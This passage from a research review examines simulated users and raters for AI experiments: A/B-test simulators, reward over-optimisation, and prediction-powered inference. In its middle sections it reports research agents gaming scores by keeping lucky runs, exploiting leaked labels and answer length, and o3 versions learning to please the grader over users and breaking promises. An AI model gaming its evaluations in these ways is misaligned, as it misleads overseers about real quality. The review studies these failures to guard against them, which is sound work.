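GPT-4 also exaggerated the effects. Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, says the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and notes that combining the predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. If the exaggeration were always twofold, a team could correct for it by halving each prediction.

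Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions with the same goal. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A research loop choosing between 20 ways of explaining fractions is more like a megastudy than a collection of unrelated experiments, so the lower correlations are probably the better guide to how accurate its predictions would be.

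### Simulated and live A/B tests

Few published studies compare simulated A/B tests of products with live ones. The main examples are about web pages and marketing, so they offer little direct evidence about changes to an AI assistant.

Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent A/B*, simulated one test of a shorter list of search filters on Amazon, with 500 agents shopping in each condition. The agents made 414 purchases with the shorter list and 403 with the original. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant, but if each agent bought at most once, a standard test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Its direction matched a live test with two million people, but a random guess would match the direction of a single test half the time.

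Shopify's *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50 live tests of shop redesigns. It built simulated shoppers from each shop's past browsing data and had 600 of them use both versions of the shop in a real browser. The simulation correctly predicted whether more or fewer shoppers would add something to their basket in 77% of tests (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%), and took about five minutes per shop. The predicted and real changes correlated at 0.55. Accuracy fell to 44% without the shoppers' behavioural profiles and to 42% without a memory of earlier steps. Li and colleagues chose shops with substantial design changes and plenty of traffic, so subtler changes might be harder to predict.

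In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon (2026) correctly predicted the direction of 75% of 20 tests on clicks and 80% of 20 tests on subscriptions. They started with more than 90 tests and excluded those whose real result was unclear. They also report that an earlier system, SimAB, predicted 67% of 47 tests correctly.

Accuracy depended heavily on how Benomar and colleagues posed the question. When each simulated customer rated one design at a time, accuracy on clicks was only 40%. It reached 75% when the customer saw both designs together and rated each from 1 to 10. Benomar and colleagues think a comparison gives the model a reference point. It may also reduce user drift, since the model answers as one person who has seen both designs. But real customers in an A/B test see only one design and may not notice a difference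 that is obvious side by side.

Benomar and colleagues report their best method's accuracy on the same 40 tests they used to find the method, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Accuracy also depended on the model. With the same method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 78% of all the tests correctly, while the more capable Opus predicted 60%.

The most sceptical assessment, also from Amazon, is Hut and Masoero's *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026). They simulated 67 past marketing tests, about a third of which had been inconclusive. Each simulation used 1,000 agents, each representing a real customer from the original test. The simulations predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time, but always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time. With a margin of error of about 12 points, this difference is weak evidence of predictive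 skill, particularly because the simulator tended to predict improvements.

The live results were noisy too. Hut and Masoero estimate that if Amazon had run each test again, the two results would have agreed on the direction only 69% of the time. A simulator that predicted the true effects correctly could match the live results more often than a rerun would, but these tests do little to distinguish a good simulator from a poor one.

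The simulator also greatly exaggerated the effects. Its average error was several times the size of a typical real effect, and its recommendation to launch, reject or call the test inconclusive matched the historical one only 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A likely reason for the exaggeration is that an agent asked about a banner always considers it, whereas many customers scroll past it.

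To correct this, Hut and Masoero compared simulated and real behaviour from before each test, when every customer saw the same page, and used the difference to adjust the predictions. This reduced the squared error about 77-fold on 16 tests. Part of the gain may come from moving the predictions closer to zero, since a prediction near zero is usually close to correct when real effects are small.

### When the model already knows the result

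Leakage occurs when a model's training data contain the result it has to predict. The model can then repeat a published finding without being able to predict a new one.

The five experiments Park and colleagues used came from well-known papers published between 2015 and 2017, so Claude Opus 5.5 had very likely learned about them. One paper's title states that dehumanising people increases some kinds of violence. Park and colleagues found almost no effect among their participants (d = 0.04), but their demographic simulation produced a clear one (d = 0.23). The experiment can't show whether the model was repeating the published claim or found the idea plausible for other reasons.

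Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for leakage by separately analysing studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. The correlations remained high, which is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just remembering results. But a newer model may have learned from those studies, so the archive can't provide this check for every future model.

Results from private A/B tests are less likely to be in the training data, but information can still leak if researchers tune a simulator on the tests used to score it or choose simulated customers from a list of the people who took part. Hut and Masoero used such a list, and they point out that a team predicting a future test wouldn't have it.

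Predicting results before anyone collects the data avoids these problems. In a study described in TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4 estimated the average answers to two new personality questionnaires before 600 people completed them. Its estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 for questions based on a psychiatric manual and 0.85 for questions based on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 couldn't have been trained on the answers, but the study didn't test whether it could predict the effect of a change.

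### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

A team can apply the same principle to treatment effects by predicting its own unpublished experiments:

1. Select the next experiments by a fixed rule, such as every A/B test planned for the next three months. Include tests that the simulator expects to fail.
2. Fix the model version, prompts, simulated people and method of analysis. A hosted model can change without notice, so run all the simulations now.
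3. Check the negative controls for user drift.
4. Record the predicted direction and size of each effect, with a margin of error, in a dated file that nobody can edit. Record some simple predictions too, such as "always an improvement", "no effect" and the forecasts of experienced staff.
5. Run the live tests without showing the predictions to the people who run them or decide what to launch.
6. Score every prediction, including those for tests with unclear results. Report the direction, the size and the ranking of competing changes separately.

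Neither the Shopify study nor the Amazon studies report predictions fixed in this way before the live results were known. The main obstacle is the number of experiments needed, which is about 110 independent ones for an 80% chance of distinguishing a simulator that is right 70% of the time from a rule that is right 57% of the time. A large shopping site that runs thousands of tests a year could run that many quickly. A company that tests one new version of its assistant each month would need about nine years, so it would have to combine its results with other companies' or test many smaller changes.

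## Letting automated research optimise against simulated feedback

A simulator can predict people's feedback well in a test and still mislead a research loop that searches for high scores. The test usually uses ordinary responses that nobody picked for their effect on the simulator. The search keeps whichever responses score highest, and these may be ones people would like or ones the simulator overrates.

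### Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

Suppose an assistant writes 100 explanations of why 6 divided by a half is 12, and the team keeps the one that a simulated rater scores highest. Put the rater's scores and the explanations' real quality on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both follow a normal distribution and they correlate at 0.8, then:

real quality = 0.8 × score + error

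The error averages zero at every score. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected quality of the top-scoring explanation is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0. It is still much better than a typical explanation, but a fifth of its apparent advantage isn't real.

With errors like these, more searching always improves the result, but by less than it raises the score. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one explanation in 1,000 ends with a line such as "every pupil who read this understood it", which adds 10 standard deviations to the score without helping the reader.

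| Explanations searched | Highest score, ordinary errors only | Real quality, ordinary errors only | Real quality if 1 in 1,000 fools the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

A test on 300 ordinary explanations has a 74% chance of containing no such line, so the rater could easily pass. A search through 1,000 explanations has a 63% chance of finding at least one such line, and would then select an explanation that contains it. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by training the model to write such lines regularly.

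### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while the real human response stops improving or falls. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, because asking people about every version would have been expensive. They trained other reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised against those, and used the gold model to measure the real effect.

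They measured how far optimisation had moved the assistant from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that Mehri and colleagues used to compare real and simulated users:

d = √KL(new assistant, original assistant)

They then fitted a curve for each of two ways of optimising. In best-of-n, the assistant writes n responses and the reward model picks one.

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

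reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The gold score starts at zero. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means an earlier decline. Setting the slope to zero gives the turning points:

best-of-n: d = α / (2β)

reinforcement learning: d = e^(α/β − 1)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula can be used to estimate the number of responses beyond which the gold score falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which takes about 148 responses. The score is slightly lower with 10,000 responses (0.81) than with 10 (0.83).

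Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made the curves predictable. Larger assistants gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but over-optimised by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove over-optimisation in these methods, and may have made it worse.

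Recent work has tested for the same pattern with newer kinds of rater. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions with rewards based on written criteria. The model's score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its training score kept rising to 72%.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which real quality could rise and then fall, improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the rater's errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

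Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a team should search with a given amount of human data. In simplified form, their answer is:

largest possible gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln M))

Here σ is the standard deviation of response quality, K is the KL divergence the team allows, and M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model. For best-of-n, K is a little less than ln n, so the K part of the formula is the selection effect from the previous section. The ln M part is the limit set by the data. Once K reaches ln M, further search adds risk but little benefit.

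The largest possible gain grows very slowly with more data. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the gain by only 41%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people. Such studies are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but a team can't use them to find the turning point for its own users.

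### Fifty experiments by an agent

*When does autoresearch need a human?*, a study by Prolific, tested a small automated research loop with human raters. Prolific is a company that recruits people for online research. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to improve SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small assistant, using autoresearch. In this framework by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training script, runs it, reads the score, and keeps or discards the change.

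The training data consisted of pairs of responses, and GPT-4 judged which response in each pair was better. The agent's score was the share of held-out pairs on which training had moved the model towards GPT-4's choice, so the agent was optimising agreement with a simulated rater. The untrained model scores 0.500 by definition.

The agent made 50 attempts in about eight hours, of which 45 ran. Experiment 18 scored 0.508, but the agent couldn't repeat that result, and a deliberate attempt scored 0.454. The loop judged each change on a single run, so it couldn't distinguish a good recipe from a lucky one. The agent settled on a recipe that scored 0.492, slightly below the score without any training. Early on, it had noted that it should try LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but it never did.

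A researcher then opened a conversation with the same model and asked it to review the 50 experiments and suggest something the loop hadn't explored. This took about five minutes of the researcher's time. The model proposed using LoRA and training only on pairs in which one response was clearly better. That recipe scored 0.628, and a version with more added weights scored 0.648.

Prolific retrained two recipes from each stage on the full data, then had 305 people compare the resulting models and the untrained one on 50 everyday requests. This gave 1,507 judgements across ten pairings. The last column below comes from the Bradley–Terry strengths in *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, which combine all ten pairings.

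| Model | Agent's score | Direct wins against untrained model (95% interval) | Wins against untrained model implied by all pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: default recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% (44–61%) | 52% |
| B: agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% (43–61%) | 56% |
| C: guided session, first recipe | 0.628 | 66.4% (58–74%) | 59% |
| D: guided session, second recipe | 0.648 | 59.7% (51–68%) | 58% |

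The guided recipes clearly beat the default recipe, but there is little evidence that people preferred them to the best one the agent found alone. When people compared the agent's best recipe (B) with the guided ones (C and D), B was almost level with C (62 wins to 65) and slightly ahead of D (67 to 58). With all the pairings combined, B is only two or three points behind. Prolific emphasises the direct comparisons with the untrained model, which only the guided recipes clearly beat.

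The agent's score and the human ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 across the four trained models. Four of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation at least that high, so a random ordering would do so one time in six. Including the untrained model lowers the correlation to 0.60.

Prolific also argues that D became too much like GPT-4, because D had the highest score but ranked second to C overall. This could be true, since LLM judges often favour long, structured answers. But people who compared C and D directly chose D slightly more often (62 wins to 57), and the difference could easily be chance.

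The results by type of request are more useful to a team building a tutor. When people preferred one of two models' explanations, they chose the lower-scoring model's 50% of the time, so the score predicted their preference no better than chance, although this result comes from only 66 judgements. For personal advice, they chose the lower-scoring model's response 29% of the time.

The study covers one run with one very small model. The guided session added a person but also changed how the agent searched. The researcher didn't judge any responses or suggest a method, and a program could send the same prompt after every ten experiments. Prolific acknowledges most of these limits and suggests testing automatic prompts of this kind. It sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in showing that research needs them. The study makes a good case for asking an agent to review its whole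 search from time to time, but provides much less evidence about the value of human ratings.

### Ten agents that learned from human votes

A larger experiment gave agents the human votes themselves. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents, each running on a different frontier model, post-train the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model. Each agent had six days and 1,000 GPU-hours. Visitors to a website and a conference then compared the resulting assistants without knowing which was which.

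The best assistant, trained by GPT-6 Astra, scored about the same as NVIDIA's own version after adjusting for length and formatting (1,095 points against 1,094). Without the adjustment, it was 21 points behind. WildBench, a test in which an LLM judge scores chat answers, ranked the ten assistants in almost the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.95).

In the second stage, each agent received between 213 and 276 of the comparisons involving its own assistant and had three more days to improve that assistant. Eight of the ten assistants gained on NVIDIA's version in a new round of human votes, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. The agents also had extra time and computing power, so the earlier votes may not account for all of the gain.

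People had chosen the longer answer in 72% of the decisive first-stage votes, and some agents noticed. One concluded that length was "the only lever". Another used a reward model to choose between versions, though by the agent's own measurement it predicted votes only about as well as answer length did. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash increased its median answer length from 61 to 508 tokens and gained 172 points, even after the adjustment for length. Part of that gain was probably real improvement, since many of its earlier answers had been too short to be useful. Another assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length, so agents found other ways to improve too.

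The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with human voters, but its score for giving harmful help, which the voters weren't checking for, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 on a 100-point scale. As with the withdrawn GPT-4o update, real human approval was only a proxy for what the developers should have wanted.

The two stages also allow a more demanding test of the LLM judge. WildBench still ranked the assistants much as people did after the second stage (0.79). But a research loop depends on detecting whether a change helped. In the published scores, the rank correlation between each assistant's change on WildBench and its change in human rating is only about 0.26. With ten assistants, a correlation that small is indistinguishable from no relationship. The human ratings are noisy, so the true correlation could be higher, but the 0.95 figure was clearly a poor guide to how well the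 judge would detect improvements.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested what agents can do when researchers put a lot of work into the score. In the earlier of two 2026 studies, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses was the preferred one, so the agents were in effect building a simulated rater without seeing the correct answers. Their score was:

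gap recovered = (accuracy achieved − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But one of the agents' best methods made no detectable difference when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

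The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They kept lucky runs, found patterns in the data that gave away answers, and worked out some hidden labels from small changes in their scores. Limiting how often they could request a score helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten requests over hundreds of hours of work.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't easily overfit. Such evaluations are even harder to design for human responses, which have no reusable answer key.

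The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had more safeguards. It used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For each behaviour, an agent had to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. If any one did not improve, the total score was zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate model checked their code before each run. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret.

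The top-scoring method improved scores on the secret benchmark for all ten behaviours. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which is good evidence for using several measures. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours those ideas covered. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods had been equally good, chance would have made the best one look about 2.6 standard errors better than average.

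A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In two thirds of those cases, the agent had only trained the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reports as its best.

The protection against side effects was weaker. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but the winning methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the check used 200 test prompts, too few to confirm a drop of that size.

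Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Both scores come from the automated audits the agent was optimising against, in which models play the user and judge the conversation. The experiment is strong evidence that an agent can optimise against simulated feedback, but it doesn't show how people would respond to the resulting model.

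### Learning to please the grader

An assistant can also learn to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

The difficulty is that a model trying to help users and a model trying to please the grader behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. So the researchers made them want different things. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader preferred, for example, single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured:

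gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when users prefer them)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Converting the rates to log-odds made common and rare habits comparable. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, this gap grew from the early version to the late one. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The growth was therefore specific to the grader, although small or uncertain on some tasks.

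In another test, what the grader rewarded conflicted with what OpenAI's leadership wanted on a question of honesty. The late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the early version were 40% and 24%.

These results come from coding tasks, and the "users" existed only in the invented documents. Nobody has yet shown that training against a simulated reader of maths explanations has the same effect. If it did, the assistant would look more helpful with every round of training, and it would differ from a helpful assistant only where the simulated reader was wrong about real readers.

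### Warning signs

A team can watch for most of these problems while the loop is running.

- **The score rises but an independent measure doesn't.** In *Rubric Dropout*, the difference between the training score and the separate test grew from 29 to 44 points.
- **A gain comes with a sudden change in style.** Longer answers or repeated phrases may have earned the score by themselves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a rewritten prompt that raised the match between an AI's explanations and the expected ones from 23% to 80% by copying their vocabulary, without making it any better at finding defects.
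- **The best result doesn't survive a second run.** The agent in the Prolific study spent most of its time building on a score it couldn't reproduce.
- **The predicted win rate goes far beyond anything in the human data.** If people have never preferred one version to another more than 60% of the time, a prediction of 90% is more likely to be an error than a breakthrough.
- **New versions side with the rater where it is known to be wrong.** A team can keep a set of questions on which people and the simulated rater disagree, and check which way each version moves.
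- **The agent's notes are about the score.** Plans to resubmit the same model, or guesses about what the grader checks, are a reason to read the rest of the log.

### Fresh human judgements

The most reliable protection is to have people compare new versions from time to time, using requests and responses that the loop has never seen. The judgements have to be fresh because each time a team uses a test to choose between versions, even a hidden one, it partly selects versions that happened to do well on it by luck. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, so they needed a different test to measure how well the chosen methods worked.

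People should compare the new version with the original as well as with the previous one, because a series of gains or losses can go unnoticed when each is too small to measure.

The new judgements can also update the simulator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the last.

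A related problem suggests how to use a small number of real results well. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained research agents with a model that predicted how their experiments would turn out, because running every experiment was too slow. They proved an upper limit on how far such training ends up from the best possible result:

shortfall ≤ a part that shrinks with training + a part that grows with bias² + a part that grows with noise²

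No amount of extra training removes the simulator's bias, meaning its consistent error, so about 10% of the experiments were run for real. At each step, the real results were used to correct the scale of the predicted scores, and were given more weight when the predictions were unreliable.

| Training signal for the larger agent | Average percentile in unseen machine-learning competitions | GPU-hours |
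|---|---|---|
| Real results only | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predicted results only | 16.1 | 330 |
| Both, without correction | 16.8 | not reported |
| Both, with correction | 21.6 | 349 |

Mixing in real results barely helped. Most of the benefit came from using them to correct the predictions. A team could use human ratings the same way, but Yang and colleagues' correction for bias only stretches or compresses the scores, so a simulated rater that prefers the wrong explanation will still prefer it afterwards. Human ratings also take longer to arrive than the results of a program, so the correction would lag behind changes in the assistant.

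### Several simulators, and less search

Using several simulated raters helps if they make different mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, one rater's scores correlated with real quality at 0.80. Averaging three equally good raters with unrelated errors would raise the correlation to 0.92, and the best of 100 explanations would have an expected quality of 2.3 instead of 2.0. If the raters' errors were correlated at 0.8, averaging would raise the correlation with real quality only to 0.82. Three prompts for the same model are therefore a poor substitute for raters that learned from different people or use different evidence. It also makes sense to keep one rater out of the search, so that its scores remain an independent check.

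The remaining protection is to search less. A team can limit how far training moves the assistant from its starting point, and raise that limit only as it collects more human data. It can limit how often agents see a score, although the experience of Wen and colleagues suggests that a loose limit achieves little. It can also repeat the training of any promising version before accepting it. Averaging the scores of four independent runs halves the random variation in the result, so a version is less likely to win by luck.

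A team should also decide in advance when to stop. If two successive human comparisons show no gain while the simulated score keeps rising, the team should go back to the version people liked best and collect new human data before the agents continue.

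## Dividing the work between simulated and real people

A team with a simulated rater and a limited budget for real ones can use both. The simulated rater judges every answer, and people judge a small random sample of them. The team uses the sample to estimate the average error, then subtracts it from the simulated rater's average score. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023.

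### Correcting a simulated average

Suppose the company with the maths assistant wants to know how often pupils would prefer a new version's explanations to the current version's. It takes these steps:

1. Have both versions answer 50,000 real questions, and have the simulated rater estimate the chance that a pupil would prefer the new version's answer. The average is 58%.
2. Draw another 1,000 questions at random from the same source and show the answers to pupils. They choose the new version 51% of the time.
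3. Run the simulated rater on those 1,000 questions too. Its average is 57%.
4. The rater was 6 points too high where pupils checked it, so subtract 6 points from 58%. The estimate is 52%.

Let Y be a pupil's choice (1 for the new version, 0 for the current one) and f the rater's prediction. Only the rater judges N questions, and both the rater and pupils judge n. Then:

estimate = average of f over the N questions + average of (Y − f) over the n questions

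variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

A simulated rater that scores 6 points too high raises the first average by 6 points and lowers the second by 6, so its bias cancels. Adding simulated judgements shrinks only the first part of the variance, because the second part depends on how many people the team asks.

The bias cancels only if the pupils and questions in the small sample are representative of the whole. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) requires the human-labelled and simulated cases to come from the same population. If the 1,000 judgements came from keen pupils who volunteered, the rater's scores might be 6 points too high for them and 15 points too high for everyone else.

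The labels also have to come from people, because correcting one language model with another's answers would leave any bias they share. Hiring crowd workers doesn't guarantee this. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* describes a study which estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers had used a language model to do the task they were given.

The method corrects only an average, such as a win rate. The simulated rater's individual judgements remain as biased as before, so training against the rater is no safer.

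### What each human judgement is worth

Subtracting the average error removes bias, but an inaccurate rater also adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the predictions an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = average of Y over n + λ × (average of f over N − average of f over n)

With λ = 0.5, the example gives 51 + 0.5 × (58 − 57) = 51.5%. The rater's predictions help only by adjusting for luck in which questions the pupils saw. Here, the rater scored the new version one point lower on those questions than on the rest, which suggests that they suited the new version slightly less.

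With unlimited simulated judgements, the variance is:

variance = [Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(Y, f) + λ² × Var(f)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). Substituting that value gives:

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/n

Here ρ is the correlation between the rater's predictions and individual pupils' choices. Without the rater, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. The n human labels are therefore worth as much as a larger number of labels used alone:

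effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule for planning a study. For the usual 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a team needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / difference²

A choice between two closely matched versions has a variance of about 0.25. Without a simulator, detecting a 52% win rate against 50% therefore takes 7.85 × 0.25/0.02², or about 4,900 comparisons. Detecting a win rate of 50.2%, the smallest gain among Meta's pre-launch models, would take about 490,000.

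| Correlation with individual choices | 1,000 human labels count as | Human labels needed to detect 52% against 50% | How often two people must agree for this correlation to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4,900 | 50% |
| 0.37 | 1,160 | 4,230 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1,330 | 3,680 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 1,560 | 3,140 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 5,260 | 930 | 91% |
| 0.95 | 10,260 | 480 | 95% |

The last column comes from the noise ceiling. If each version wins about half the time overall and two people judging the same pair agree with probability a, a simulator with no information about the individual voter can reach at most ρ² = 2a − 1. When people agree 65% of the time, a perfect simulator can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 30%. A tenfold reduction requires a correlation of about 0.95, so people would have to agree 95% of the time, which is rare when they are judging which of two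 good explanations is clearer.

Current judges are well below that. GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026). If a judge only picks a winner, both sides win equally often and there are no ties, that agreement rate gives a correlation of about 0.37 and a saving of 13%.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that giving predictions full weight makes an estimate less precise than using human labels alone when the variance of the predictions is more than twice their covariance with the human labels (Var(f) > 2 × Cov(Y, f)). For a judge that only names a winner, this happens whenever it agrees with people less than 75% of the time. At 68% agreement, a team using full weight would need about 27% more human labels than it would with no judge.

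High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving either. Suppose people find 90% of replies acceptable, and a judge approves 90% of them at random. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time, but its scores have zero correlation with theirs. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method of combining random samples of yes-or-no scores can exceed the 1/(1 − ρ²) limit. They also prove that a judge that is right no more often than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This is a problem when testing a new model that may be better than every available judge.

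### The savings so far

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) reports the most direct test, which used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate win rates between pairs of assistants. The best ready-made judges reduced the number of human votes needed by 12.2% on average. A small reward model reduced it by 8.3% without further training, and by 24.8% after training on votes about other assistants. These savings matched the ones predicted from the correlation between the judges' ratings and the human votes, so a team can measure that correlation in a small pilot to find out whether the method is worth using.

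Surveys show similar or smaller gains. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated answers to questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Averages of the simulated answers alone were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 human answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. But combining the two was only as useful as having 1% to 7% more human answers on average, and 14% more in the best case. Giving the simulated answers full weight was as bad as having 32% to 43% fewer human answers.

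Krsteski and colleagues also found that a team with a fixed number of human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for training the simulator. This is consistent with the Chatbot Arena result, where the extra training used existing votes. A sensible rule is to train the simulator on existing labels and keep newly collected ones for the correction.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tests the correction in machine translation. Only about 30% of the 95% confidence intervals calculated from an LLM judge's scores alone contained the true difference between two systems. With the correction, close to 95% did, and the intervals were narrower than those from human scores alone.

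Gao and colleagues recommend having people judge both systems on the same inputs. Using different inputs for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimates by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset. They warn that with few human labels the standard test can produce too many false differences, and offer a permutation test for such cases.

The largest saving comes from simulated consumers. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how particular people would rate films, jokes, music and books. In their experiments, none of which were live A/B tests, the method needed a sample up to 30% smaller to tell which of two items people liked more. They also tried using only the predicted direction of the difference, making the test more sensitive in that direction and less sensitive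 in the other. This helped with films, where the predictions were good, but could make the test worse for jokes.

A saving of 10% to 30% is useful, but it won't remove a bottleneck that slows research tenfold. The method also doesn't shorten tests that take a fixed time, such as the one-week memory test.

### Choosing which cases people judge

A team can often gain more by deciding carefully where to send people. Suppose pupils are evenly split on half of the questions, and on the other half 90% choose the same explanation, which the simulated rater predicts correctly. The variance left after using the rater is 0.25 for the contested questions and 0.09 for the clear ones. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, derive this rule for dividing up the human labels:

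number of labels ∝ √(importance × remaining variance / cost per label)

The square roots of 0.25 and 0.09 are 0.5 and 0.3, so out of 800 labels, 500 should go to contested questions and 300 to clear ones. The clear questions still get a substantial share because the team has to check that the rater is right about them.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the rule on two large surveys. Combining simulated and human answers while spreading people evenly across the questions reduced the squared error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Assigning more people to the questions that the simulator predicted poorly raised the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%, which is equivalent to needing about a tenth fewer people for the same accuracy. They identified these questions in advance from their wording, using a model trained on earlier questions. For 26 of the 68 questions in one survey and 40 of the 133 in the other, the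 simulated answers were so uninformative that the best weight to give them was zero.

A team without past data can learn where it needs human labels as it spends its budget. Ye, Lyu and Tao's method first collects a few labels for every item, then adds each new label where it should reduce the error most for its cost. On the same 68-question survey, it needed up to 6.9% fewer labels than a method using only human answers.

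Choosing which cases people judge makes the human sample unrepresentative, so the team has to correct for the selection. In the 800-label example, it should estimate the result separately for contested and clear questions, then average the two estimates, weighting each by how common that kind of question is. If the chance of selection changes as results come in, the team should weight each judgement by one divided by its chance of being selected. A judgement with a 5% chance then counts ten times as much as one with a 50% chance.

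*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this to ranking ten models with 10,000 comparisons. Spreading the comparisons evenly identified the best model with confidence in 38% of trials. Concentrating them on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding an LLM judge's predictions raised it to 74%. A reward model supplied the "human" votes in these trials, so the gains with real people could differ.

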